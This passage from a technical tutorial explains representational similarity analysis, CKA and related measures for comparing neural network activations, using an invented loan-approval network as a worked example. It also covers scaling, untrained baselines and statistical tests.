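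With a large model, how the activations are scaled can determine the whole result. Applications a and d point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. If the invented layer had a fourth unit whose activation was 100 for every application, their similarity would be 0.999. Centring would remove that unit's effect, because its activation is constant. But if its activation were 100 for half of the applications and 110 for the other half, the unit would account for 83% of the variance even after centring.

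In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this problem in all four language models they tested, each with 768 units per layer. In one layer of XLNet, a single unit contributed 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random words. In a late layer of BERT, similarities calculated without the most dominant unit explained only about 5% of the variation in the original similarities, so that unit largely determined which words appeared similar. After they centred and scaled every unit, the similarities were closer to human judgments of which words are related.

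They also set units to zero one at a time and found that the units that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. However, Sun and colleagues found that massive activations, which stay nearly constant whatever the input, are indispensable to the model. An analyst should therefore scale such units in the recording, not in the model. Massive activations are still common, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their onset to a single unit in the input to one block of each model.

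Scaling can't correct every imbalance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that similarity analysis can also mislead when some learned features influence a network's activations more than others.

### Two baselines

Some structure in a recording comes from the inputs or the network's architecture and would be there without any training. To find out how much, the analyst repeats the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights.

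*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish's brain scan. The paper trained decoders to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations, then did the same with 100 randomly reset copies of the model. The decoders did better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better on any layer than on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, decoders did better on the trained model than on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves, so its presence isn't evidence that the model learned to compute it.

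Researchers can compute a p-value by counting the untrained copies that score at least as well as the trained model, adding 1, and dividing by the total number of untrained copies plus 1. The p-value is low when untrained copies rarely do as well. With 20 copies the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

To make an untrained copy, the analyst can use the model's weights from before training or draw new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. She can also keep the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and randomize everything after them, which isolates what the later layers add. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried all of these on models with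 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. On the usual measures, sparse autoencoder features from the random copies often scored similarly to those from the trained models. These measures didn't capture that the random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

The other baseline applies the analysis directly to the raw input features. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare the first layers of image networks. Two networks with heavily randomized weights scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it, because images with similar pixels stay similar in an early layer. Cui and colleagues then removed the part of each network's similarities between images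 that they could predict from the pixels. The scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In the deeper layers, the correction made little difference to which pairs the researchers could detect.

In the invented example, suppose the form reaches the network as two numbers, 1 or 0 for income and 1 or 0 for district. In this raw input, income and district each account for half of the variance, with no interaction. The layer raises income's share to 76% and adds an interaction. A layer with random weights might do the same, so the auditor also needs the untrained copies to tell whether training caused either change.

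### What a report must state

Someone who wants to repeat the recording needs to know:

- the exact version of the model and the numerical precision. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that activations in Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold and became infinite;
- every input, or the rule that generated them, with the number for each combination of factors and any confounds that remain;
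- the exact text the model received, including markers and line breaks;
- which inputs the analyst held out, when she did so and how she kept near-copies together;
- the layer, whether its numbering starts at 0 or 1, and the point within it where she recorded;
- the token position, or which tokens went into the average;
- how she centred and scaled the activations, which inputs she used to calculate the averages and standard deviations, and whether she removed any units;
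- how much of the variance the largest few units account for, and whether the finding changes with scaling;
- how she made the untrained copies, how many there were, and the results for them and for the raw inputs;
- every layer, token position and dataset she tried, including those where the finding failed.

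## Mapping which inputs a model treats as similar

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) shows which inputs produce similar activations in a layer. The analyst records the layer's activations, makes a table of the distances between them for each pair of inputs, and compares these distances with those that various hypotheses predict.

The method grew out of the difficulty of matching brain activity to a model's activity. A brain scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, whereas a computer model of vision has units, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which voxel. The same problem arises when researchers compare two people, or a person and a monkey. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoids it by comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. If two photographs produce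 similar patterns in the brain, they should also produce similar patterns in a good model, whichever units it uses. The paper demonstrates the method by comparing brain scans of responses to visual objects with computational models ranging from simple to complex.

*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying idea to earlier work by psychologists, who mapped how similar people judged things to be. The paper's free software, rsatoolbox, collects the improvements to the method researchers have made since 2008, and most of the advice below on distances and statistics follows it.

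### Filling the table

The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) has a row and a column for every input, and each cell holds the distance between the activations for two inputs. In a new invented network for the lender, application a (high income, district A) has activations of 2, 1 and 0.5, and application b (high income, district B) has activations of 2, −1 and −0.5. They differ by 0, 2 and 1, so the squared distance between them is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. Repeating this calculation for every pair, including those with applications c (low income, district A) and d (low income, district B), fills the matrix.

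| Squared distance (invented) | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| c | 17 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| d | 20 | 17 | 5 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because each application's distance from itself is zero, and the two halves mirror each other. Four applications therefore give six separate numbers, and N inputs give N(N − 1)/2, which grows quickly as N increases. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared language models' activations with the word associations that the models themselves produced, using a sample of 500,000 word pairs.

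*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasizes and which it plays down. In the invented table, the two pairs with the same income are each 5 apart, and every pair with different incomes is at least 17 apart.

### Choosing a distance

The squared Euclidean distance between two patterns x and y adds up the squared differences over all units k:

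d² = Σ (xₖ − yₖ)²

Euclidean distance suits a trained network without built-in randomness, because the recorded activations have no noise and their size may matter. Squared Euclidean distance is easier to break into components than the unsquared distance, because contributions from perpendicular directions add up.

Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns across units:

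r = Σ (xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xₖ − x̄)² · Σ (yₖ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average activations of each pattern. The distance is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites. It ignores how active the layer is overall, which is useful in brain scans, where a voxel averages many cells and the overall level can hide other differences. It is a poor choice when some inputs barely activate the layer, because the patterns for two such inputs may be only noise. Unrelated noise gives a distance of about 1, even though no decoder could distinguish the inputs.

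Correlation distance also depends on which sign each unit is given. In the invented layer, the correlation distance is 0.12 between a and b and 0.60 between c and d, although the two pairs have equal Euclidean distances. Reversing the sign of unit 2 for every application would swap these two values without changing any Euclidean distance. Many studies of language models instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Cosine distance does not subtract each pattern's average, and one very active unit can dominate it, as in XLNet.

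The cross-validated distance is for noisy recordings. Noise pushes two patterns in random directions, and in a space with many dimensions that nearly always pushes them apart, so ordinary distances come out too large. The remedy is to record everything twice and multiply the differences from the first recording (′) by those from the second (″):

d²cv = Σ (xₖ′ − yₖ′)(xₖ″ − yₖ″)

Suppose two inputs would have the same activation without noise, but the first recording shows a difference of 1 and the second a difference of −1. Each recording alone gives a squared distance of 1, while the cross-validated distance multiplies the two differences and gives −1. Over many repetitions, the cross-validated distance averages to zero, the true distance, but the squared distance from a single recording averages above zero. Analysts should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros brings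 the bias back. A common variant, crossnobis, also gives less weight to directions in which the recording is noisy.

Even if a network always returns the same activations for the same input, analysts often represent a concept by an average, for instance over twenty sentences about bribery, and another twenty would give a slightly different average. To account for this variation, an analyst can split the sentences into two halves and treat them as two recordings, provided that the halves don't share near-copies.

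With brain data, the choice can determine whether the experiment works. If the noise differs between inputs and there are no repeated recordings, even the order of the distances may be wrong, and van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a different experimental design.

### Writing the RDM that each hypothesis predicts

To test a hypothesis about what a layer represents, the analyst writes down the distance it predicts between each pair of inputs. If the hypothesis is that the layer represents income, she enters 0 for pairs with the same income and 1 for pairs with different incomes. She fills in a second column the same way for district, and a third for the interaction between income and district. Unit 3 has the same activation for a and d, and the opposite activation for b and c, so the third column has 0 for the pairs (a, d) and (b, c) and 1 for all other pairs.

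| Pair (invented) | Squared distance | Income | District | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, d | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, d | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c, d | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hypotheses can be columns of zeros and ones, or they can predict graded distances, such as the difference between two applicants' salaries. They can also come from human judgments or another model.

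The simplest comparison correlates the column of measured distances with the column for one hypothesis. The Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the units of measurement. This is necessary because a hypothesis like "district matters" doesn't predict whether two applications should be 4 or 400 apart. If a hypothesis predicts only which distances should be larger, a rank correlation is safer. The usual one, Spearman's, tends to give higher scores to hypotheses that predict many equal distances, as the three columns above do. Rsatoolbox therefore recommends a version called ρa, which averages over the ways of breaking the ties. One of rsatoolbox's more elaborate comparisons is equivalent to centred kernel alignment (CKA).

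### Why hypotheses have to be fitted together

Unit 2 of the invented layer encodes the district exactly, but the layer's measured distances correlate 0.98 with the income hypothesis, −0.33 with district and −0.65 with the interaction. An auditor who relied only on these correlations would report that the layer represents income and almost certainly not district.

The negative correlation comes from income. The pairs that share a district (a with c, b with d) have different incomes, so they are far apart. The other two pairs (a with b, c with d) are close because they have the same income, even though their districts differ. Taken alone, the district hypothesis appears backwards. But every pair in this design differs in exactly two of the three properties, so the three columns always add up to 2 and the three correlations must add up to zero. The district hypothesis therefore could not do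 well once income dominated.

Fitting the hypotheses together removes the problem. The analyst looks for three weights such that

squared distance = w₁ × income + w₂ × district + w₃ × interaction

From the table, w₂ + w₃ = 5, w₁ + w₃ = 17 and w₁ + w₂ = 20. The only solution is w₁ = 16 for income, w₂ = 4 for district and w₃ = 1 for the interaction, and it reproduces all six distances. These weights are the squares of 4, 2 and 1, the gaps on the three units.

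This fit has no intercept, a constant added to every prediction. With an intercept, the weights 12, 0 and −3 plus a constant of 8 would fit the six distances just as well, and district would again appear to have no effect. Standardizing the columns before the fit has the same effect, since subtracting each column's average amounts to including an intercept. Real studies usually have several inputs for each combination of properties. Some pairs then differ in none of the listed properties, so the intercept can be measured as the average distance that everything else produces, and the analyst should include it.

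A negative weight is also suspect, because a property that a layer represents can only push inputs apart. Analysts therefore often require the weights to be zero or more. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) did this when it compared networks with brain scans of people viewing 515 scenes. It also used the fit to calculate how much of the variation in the brain's distances each network explained that the others did not.

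Joint fitting is a good way to control for confounds that the choice of inputs could not remove. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) fitted each brain RDM with the RDMs of four trained language models, and added RDMs for an untrained model, stimulus length and experimental block. The fit attributed to a trained model only what those three could not explain. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared an RDM built from people's odd-one-out choices among sets of words with the RDMs of five language models and word embeddings. It attributes the agreement to concreteness, the degree to which a word names something one can see or touch. A high correlation between people and a model may therefore come more from one broad distinction that both make than from a shared understanding of words.

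The fit includes only the properties on the list of hypotheses, and distances due to a missing property can be attributed to a listed one. In the invented layer, leaving out the interaction changes the weights for income and district to 16.3 and 4.3. If income and district were strongly correlated among the applicants, no fit could separate them reliably. As with shares of the variance, a larger weight doesn't mean more influence on the decision.

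### Could the match be luck?

The correlation of 0.98 is based on only six numbers, so it could be due to chance. An ordinary significance test assumes the distances are independent, but they aren't, because each input appears in many pairs. *Beyond Language* (2026), a study of language models with 324 inputs, points out that each input is involved in 323 distances. Those inputs form 52,326 pairs, and a test that treated the pairs as independent would find a correlation of 0.009 significant.

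A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the inputs' labels. The analyst randomly reassigns the labels in the hypothesis RDM, moving each row together with its column, and recomputes the correlation with the unchanged measured RDM. After thousands of shuffles, she counts how often the shuffled correlation was at least as high as the real one. For example, *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* tested whether cells respond more differently to objects that are farther apart on a screen. The researchers shuffled the locations 1,000 times and accepted the match if the real correlation was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

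The invented network's four applications can be shuffled in only 24 ways, so the auditor can try them all. Eight shuffles keep a and b in one income group and c and d in the other, and give 0.98 again. Eight others give −0.33, and the remaining eight give −0.65. The p-value is 8/24, or one in three, which is the lowest possible with four applications. With two income groups of equal size, she would need at least eight applications to get a p-value below 0.05, and the lowest possible would then be 1/35.

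Shuffling the six distances separately would have given a misleadingly low p-value of 0.067 instead of 0.33, because of the 15 ways to place the two zeros in the income column, only the real one gives such a close match. In a course notebook, Luke Chang warns that shuffling cells can produce overly optimistic p-values. He also thinks the stricter test, called a Mantel test, is too conservative for small samples, and he regards the best approach as an open question. For an audit, the stricter test seems the better default, because a false alarm or false reassurance is worse than having to run another hundred test applications.

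Shuffling all the labels tests whether a layer has any relation to the hypothesis. To test whether the layer has a relation to district after allowing for income, the auditor can shuffle the district labels only among applications with the same income.

The permutation test doesn't measure how much the result would change with other inputs, so she uses the bootstrap for that. She draws N inputs at random from the original N, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She repeats the whole analysis with that draw, leaving out the zero distances between an input and its own copy. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the correlation or the weight. To compare two hypotheses, she computes both on the same draws and looks at the range of the difference. Drawing pairs instead of inputs would bring back the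 assumption that the pairs are independent. The bootstrap doesn't work for the four invented applications, because only 9% of draws would contain all of them.

To support a claim about a kind of network rather than one trained copy, an analyst needs several copies trained from different starting weights. These copies correspond to the subjects in a brain study. Resampling both subjects and inputs with a simple bootstrap overestimates the uncertainty, mainly because it counts measurement noise about three times. The rsatoolbox package includes a correction. If the analyst has fitted weights for the comparison, she should also test them on inputs left out of the fit.

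Brain studies also report a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any hypothesis could reach given the noise in the data. A network without noise has a ceiling of 1, so a lower score means the hypothesis is missing something. In the invented layer, income alone explains 96% of the variation in the distances, and the district accounts for the other 4%.

### How often RSA picks the right hypothesis

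Regression is an alternative to RSA for comparing hypotheses. When the analyst knows the properties of each input, she can use regression to predict the activations directly from those properties, estimating a separate weight for each one. In the invented layer, regression would immediately show that unit 2 depends on district.

Gao, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?* (November 2025) that regression was better at choosing between hypotheses, whatever the sample size or noise. They have since revised the study and its conclusion, and retitled it *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*.

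In the main simulations, the researchers gave each of 200 artificial stimuli 20 features and generated one response to it, such as a reaction time. They then made a second set by replacing five of the features with random but plausible values, and checked whether each method identified the true set. The response was either a weighted sum of ten features or depended on the stimulus's position along the main axis of a map built from the distances between stimuli, directly or through an S-shaped curve. They ran each condition 1,000 times, and guessing would have been right half the time.

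| Source of the response | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position on the map | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Position, through an S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

These figures are for RSA with correlation distance. Regression's lead over the Pearson version in the first row could be due to chance, as could the differences in the second row. But many of the scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. When the task was made harder by doubling the noise, RSA did better in the second condition, choosing correctly 91.2% of the time compared with 78.0% for regression.

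The choice of distance mattered at least as much as the choice between RSA and regression. With Euclidean distance, the Pearson version of RSA fell to 85.4% in the second condition and 83.4% in the third. The simulation had used correlation distance to build the map, so this result does not show that correlation distance is better in general.

Ordinary RSA gives full weight to every feature the analyst supplies, even those that don't influence the response, so irrelevant features can change its accuracy. When ten such features became strongly correlated with each other, RSA's accuracy in the first condition dropped from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression's accuracy barely changed. Adding 40 unrelated features without influence raised RSA's accuracy to 98.5%. Rescaling the features to give every independent direction the same variance lowered RSA's accuracy in all three conditions. With Euclidean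 distance, its accuracy in the second condition fell close to chance.

Gao and colleagues also simulated brain scans with 121 voxels, which resemble a layer more closely than a single reaction time does. When neighbouring voxels shared noise, the best method was pattern component modelling, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. It chose correctly 98.4% of the time, against 88.2% for RSA with correlation distance and 86.5% for regression. Crossnobis improved only on the plain squared distance (66.5% against 59.8%), and it made no difference without shared noise. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) had already shown that all three methods evaluate the same core feature of the data, and that pattern component modelling is the most powerful of the three. It is less useful for analysing a noiseless network, because much of its advantage here came from modelling the noise.

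Fitting weights does not necessarily make it easier to identify the true hypothesis. In one of the results, estimating a weight for each feature and voxel before running RSA raised the true hypothesis's correlation with new data from 0.37 to 0.62 and its rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. The choice between them therefore became no more accurate, and with shared noise it became slightly less accurate. Joint fitting estimates how much each property on an analyst's list contributes, but it can also make a wrong list look good, so she has to compare the lists on held-out inputs.

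The study's test on real data used reaction times for 4,026 English words. With every method, a word's frequency was a better predictor of how fast people recognize it than its emotional tone. In random samples of 50 words, regression produced this result 99% of the time, Euclidean RSA 98% and RSA with correlation distance 73%. The last rate is probably lower because correlation distance discards the overall level of frequency.

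A lender's auditor who has a list of applicants' attributes should run a regression as well as RSA. If the two disagree, she should check the distance measure. RSA is the better choice when she has no such list, for example when she wants to know whether a layer groups applications the way experienced loan officers do.

### RSA on language models

*Beyond Language* tests whether a language model represents a concept in the same way however it is written. The researchers gave models 324 inputs in six surface forms, some in natural language and some in formal notation, and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. They built four hypothesis RDMs. The first three predict small distances between inputs that share a concept, a surface form, or a broader type (natural language or formal notation). The fourth covers confounds such as the number of tokens and the variety of the words.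 After a permutation test and a correction for testing many layers, every RSA result in the study's summary, for concept and for form, had a p-value below 0.001.

That is strong evidence that the labels matter but weak evidence of how much, because with so many inputs even a faint trace of the concept would pass the test. The model can also represent both the concept and the surface form, as the loan network does with income and district, so a significant match with the concept RDM doesn't mean that the model no longer represents surface form. Weights from fitting both RDMs jointly would be more informative about this than separate p-values.

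*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compares hypotheses that are harder to tell apart. People hear a sharp boundary between some speech sounds that vary continuously, and the study looks for a similar effect in how models represent numbers. Under one hypothesis, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. The main alternative adds 1 to that distance when the numbers fall into different categories. With natural logarithms, 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart under both hypotheses, but 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart under the first and 1.11 under the second. The researchers averaged each number's activations over four sentences, compared the resulting RDMs with five hypotheses, and ran 10,000 permutations per layer. They registered the comparison between the two main hypotheses in advance, which kept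 them from searching for a hypothesis that happened to fit.

A warping has been reported where numbers gain a digit, as between 9 and 10. This may have less to do with perception than the comparison with speech suggests, because 10 has one more character than 9, and a layer could separate them on that basis alone. Testing numbers written as words would help settle this, since "nine" and "ten" don't differ in their number of digits.

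All of these comparisons reduce an RDM to one or a few numbers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard RSA summarizes agreement over all pairs of inputs without separating close neighbours from the broad arrangement. Two models could both place animals far from tools but differ in whether they place a wolf closer to a dog or to a fox, and their RDMs would still correlate highly. The paper proposes one version of RSA that compares agreement at different scales and another that tests which properties of the inputs the agreement depends on. A simpler check, possible with ordinary software, is to list each input's nearest neighbours and see whether they are the ones the analyst's hypothesis predicts.

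## Comparing models, layers and training stages

An analyst can compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and comparing their RDMs. She might do this to learn whether the lender's new network arranges applications as the old one did, which layer of a small model corresponds to which layer of a large one, or what fine-tuning changed. Several other measures also reduce the comparison to one number, but the measures often disagree because each ignores different properties of the representations.

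### Why units have no counterparts

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights don't number their units in the same way. Reordering the units is rarely enough to match the networks, because each can mix the same information differently across its units.

Suppose a copy of the invented loan network replaces unit 1 with 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2, and unit 2 with 0.6 times unit 2 minus 0.8 times unit 1. Application b's activations change from 2, −1 and −0.5 to 0.4, −2.2 and −0.5. Each new unit mixes income and district, so neither has a counterpart in the original. The change is a rotation, which preserves every distance between applications. The next layer can undo it with different weights, so both networks can make identical decisions.

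*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) groups measures of similarity by the differences they ignore. The strictest measures ignore only the order of the units. Others also ignore rotations and reflections. The most permissive ignore any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, if a copy of a network multiplied one unit's activity by ten, that unit would dominate the distances between the copy's responses to different inputs. This would affect a measure that ignores only rotations and reflections, but not one that ignores every invertible linear map.

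The next layer could also undo the stretching, which is a reason to ignore it. However, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that batch normalization, a common step in image networks, applies this kind of stretching and changes how a network behaves. They also cite a 2019 test by Simon Kornblith and colleagues on networks that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers, but several common measures did not.

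### Centred kernel alignment

Let X be the table of activations for one layer and Y the table for another, with the same inputs in the same rows and every column centred. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the product of two units' activations, one from each layer, summed over all inputs. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA stays the same if a layer's activations are rotated, reflected or rescaled as a whole. Because the activations are centred, adding a constant to a unit doesn't change CKA either.

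The loan network can be compared with an invented network that carries only income. The invented network's single unit has an activation of 1 for applications a and b, and −1 for c and d. Multiplying these activations by those of the loan network's unit 1 and adding the products gives 8. The same calculation gives zero for units 2 and 3, so the numerator is 8² = 64. For the loan network, XᵀX has 16, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √273, or 16.52. For the income network, YᵀY is 4. The score is 64 / (16.52 × 4) = 0.97.

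An invented network that encodes only district has activations of 1, −1, 1 and −1. For this network, the numerator is 16 and the score is 0.24. An auditor who saw only the score of 0.97 might conclude that the loan network and the income-only network were practically the same, although only the loan network encodes each applicant's district.

CKA gives more weight to large differences because it works with squared activations. If the lender retrained the loan network and unit 2 stopped activating, all information about district would be lost, but the old and new versions would still score 0.97. If retraining doubled unit 2's activations instead, the score would fall to 0.86. The size of a drop in CKA therefore doesn't reliably show which information has been lost.

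RSA gave a correlation of −0.33 between the loan layer and the district hypothesis, whereas CKA gave 0.24, because the two methods centre their tables differently. Ordinary RSA leaves out the zeros on the diagonal of each RDM and subtracts one overall average from the remaining distances. If the analyst instead uses squared Euclidean distances, keeps the diagonal, subtracts its row and column averages from each cell, and adds back the overall average, the cosine similarity between the two centred tables is exactly linear CKA. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes that researchers routinely treat RSA and CKA as separate tools despite this equivalence.

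### Canonical correlation, Procrustes distance and regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score.

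Procrustes distance keeps the shape of each cloud of points. The analyst rotates one cloud, with reflections allowed, until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖

The distance is the mismatch that remains after aligning the two clouds of points. If one layer has fewer units, a researcher can add columns of zeros to its data. A second version first scales both clouds to the same size and reports the mismatch as an angle.

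Regression predictivity is the share of variance in one layer's activations that a linear regression can predict from another layer's activations. The measure is asymmetric, because predicting layer X from layer Y is a different task from predicting Y from X.

| Measure (invented networks) | Loan layer and income-only | Loan layer and district-only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes angle (0° means the same shape) | 29° | 64° |
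| Canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the small network predicted from the loan layer | 100% | 100% |
| Variance of the loan layer predicted from the small network | 76% | 19% |

The Procrustes result separates the two small networks less sharply than CKA does because it weights each direction by its standard deviation, while CKA weights it by its variance. The cosines of the Procrustes angles are 0.87 and 0.44.

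The perfect results in the table are worthless as evidence, because the loan layer would predict random noise perfectly too. Once centred, any unit's activations for the four applications are four numbers that add up to zero, and weighted sums of the loan layer's three units can produce every such set. CCA and regression therefore need either many more inputs than units or a penalty on large weights, and in both cases a test on held-out inputs.

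In *Mind over metrics*, Williams warns against confusing how well one system predicts another with how similar their geometry is. A high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high CKA means the two systems organize their information in the same way. He recommends reporting several measures and cites a review that found well over 30 in use.

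### Why a true distance is more useful than a score

A true distance is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Regression fails the first requirement. CKA fails the second when it is subtracted from 1 to give a dissimilarity. The loan network is then 0.03 from the income-only network and 0.76 from the district-only network, so the route through it is 0.79 long. But the income-only and district-only networks are 1 apart, because their CKA is zero.

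This matters when comparing more than two networks, because grouping them by similarity assumes that two networks close to a third are fairly close to each other. Converting CKA to an angle by taking the arccosine of the score fixes the problem. The loan network is then 14.5° from the income-only network and 76.0° from the district-only network, and those two are 90° apart.

Researchers can also use distances between networks to relate a network's position among the others to its other known properties. Williams and colleagues used this approach to predict each mouse visual cortex region's place in the anatomical hierarchy from its responses to images. They applied a similar approach to a database of 432,000 artificial networks and found a surprising degree of correlation between early and deep layers.

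Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a distance built from the same ingredients as CKA. Each layer has a kernel, which is a table of similarities between inputs, and the centred kernel distance (CKD) is the distance between two centred kernels. It equals the average difference between the signals that linear decoders would read from the two systems over random tasks. Networks can also be placed as points on a map so that the distances between them exactly match the estimated CKDs, after a correction for sampling noise. Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will see this as a drawback. They claim that its errors are easier to analyse than those of other measures, but not that it is a better measure.

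### Too few inputs or too few units

CKA can be close to 1 for two layers that have nothing in common. When a layer has many more units than there are inputs, random patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another. Every input then resembles itself and nothing else, in both layers, and CKA counts this as agreement. For random activations, Murphy and colleagues give an approximation with N inputs and layers of P₁ and P₂ units:

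CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (N + 1)/P₁) × (1 + (N + 1)/P₂)]

Two unrelated layers of 4,000 units would score about 0.98 with 100 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000.

Debiased CKA leaves out each input's comparison with itself and adjusts the centring to match. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages close to zero for unrelated layers. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions by comparing two image networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings, taken from outside the head, of people looking at photographs. They then shuffled the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong photograph. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairs than for the shuffled ones with the scans, and no different with the magnetic recordings. It rose from layer to layer even in the shuffled data, so a researcher without that control could have reported that later layers were more brain-like. Debiased CKA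 was about zero for all the shuffled data. For the correct pairs, it showed slight similarity with the scans and none with the magnetic recordings.

Shuffling is an easy check for any comparison. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used it with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and debiased CKA was at most 0.0005. Debiasing doesn't make a tiny sample reliable, though. With the four loan applications, debiased CKA between the loan layer and the district-only network is −0.33, which matches the RSA result because both calculations leave out the diagonal.

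Nor does debiasing remove all of the error. Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate CKA from a finite sample without any bias. The squared CKD does have an unbiased estimate, which leaves out comparisons of an input with itself and of a unit with itself. If an analyst samples M inputs, N₁ units from one system and N₂ from the other, the bound on its variance shrinks as this sum shrinks:

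1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

With a million activations from each system, an auditor could sample 10,000 inputs and 100 units, which gives a sum of 1/10,000 + 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.0201. Sampling 1,000 of each lowers the sum to 0.003. The paper therefore recommends keeping the numbers of inputs and units roughly equal, and its tests on image networks and monkey recordings support this. The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so photographs don't need vastly larger samples than simple patterns. If the auditor records every unit in the two layers she is comparing, she isn't sampling units, so the advice for her is mainly to add inputs.

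Xiong and colleagues recommend measuring the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples inputs and units together. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the two systems are nearly identical, so a permutation test is safer in that case. Other distances also need large samples. Williams and colleagues compared convolutional layers by treating each layer as one long list of units, and a rotation-based distance was still rising after 10,000 images.

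The risk of reporting a layer that scores well by chance also grows when an analyst searches two models at once, because two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a calibration that corrects for both this problem and the bias from small samples, whichever measure the analyst uses. The hypothesis holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and inflated scores would exaggerate such a trend. A simple precaution is to repeat the whole search on shuffled inputs and compare the best real score with the best shuffled one.

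A second kind of measure can also expose errors. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports debiased CKA as its main measure and checks the trends by counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both systems.

### Noise in the training data

A low similarity score can be accurate and still be easy to misread. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate samples of the same kind of data and varied the noise in the training examples, not in the recordings. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other, rather than using CKA, which they consider unsuited to curved representations.

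The networks became more alike as the signal grew stronger relative to the noise. More training data didn't always make them more alike, because similarity was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where a network has barely enough adjustable parameters to fit its training data exactly. For a simple linear network, the paper derives a formula for the correlation between what two copies learn. If the signal's variance is five times the noise's, the correlation is 0.36 with half as many examples as input dimensions, zero with equal numbers, 0.33 with 10% more examples than dimensions and 0.83 with twice as many. Similarity showed the same dip in image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled photographs, but didn't fall to zero.

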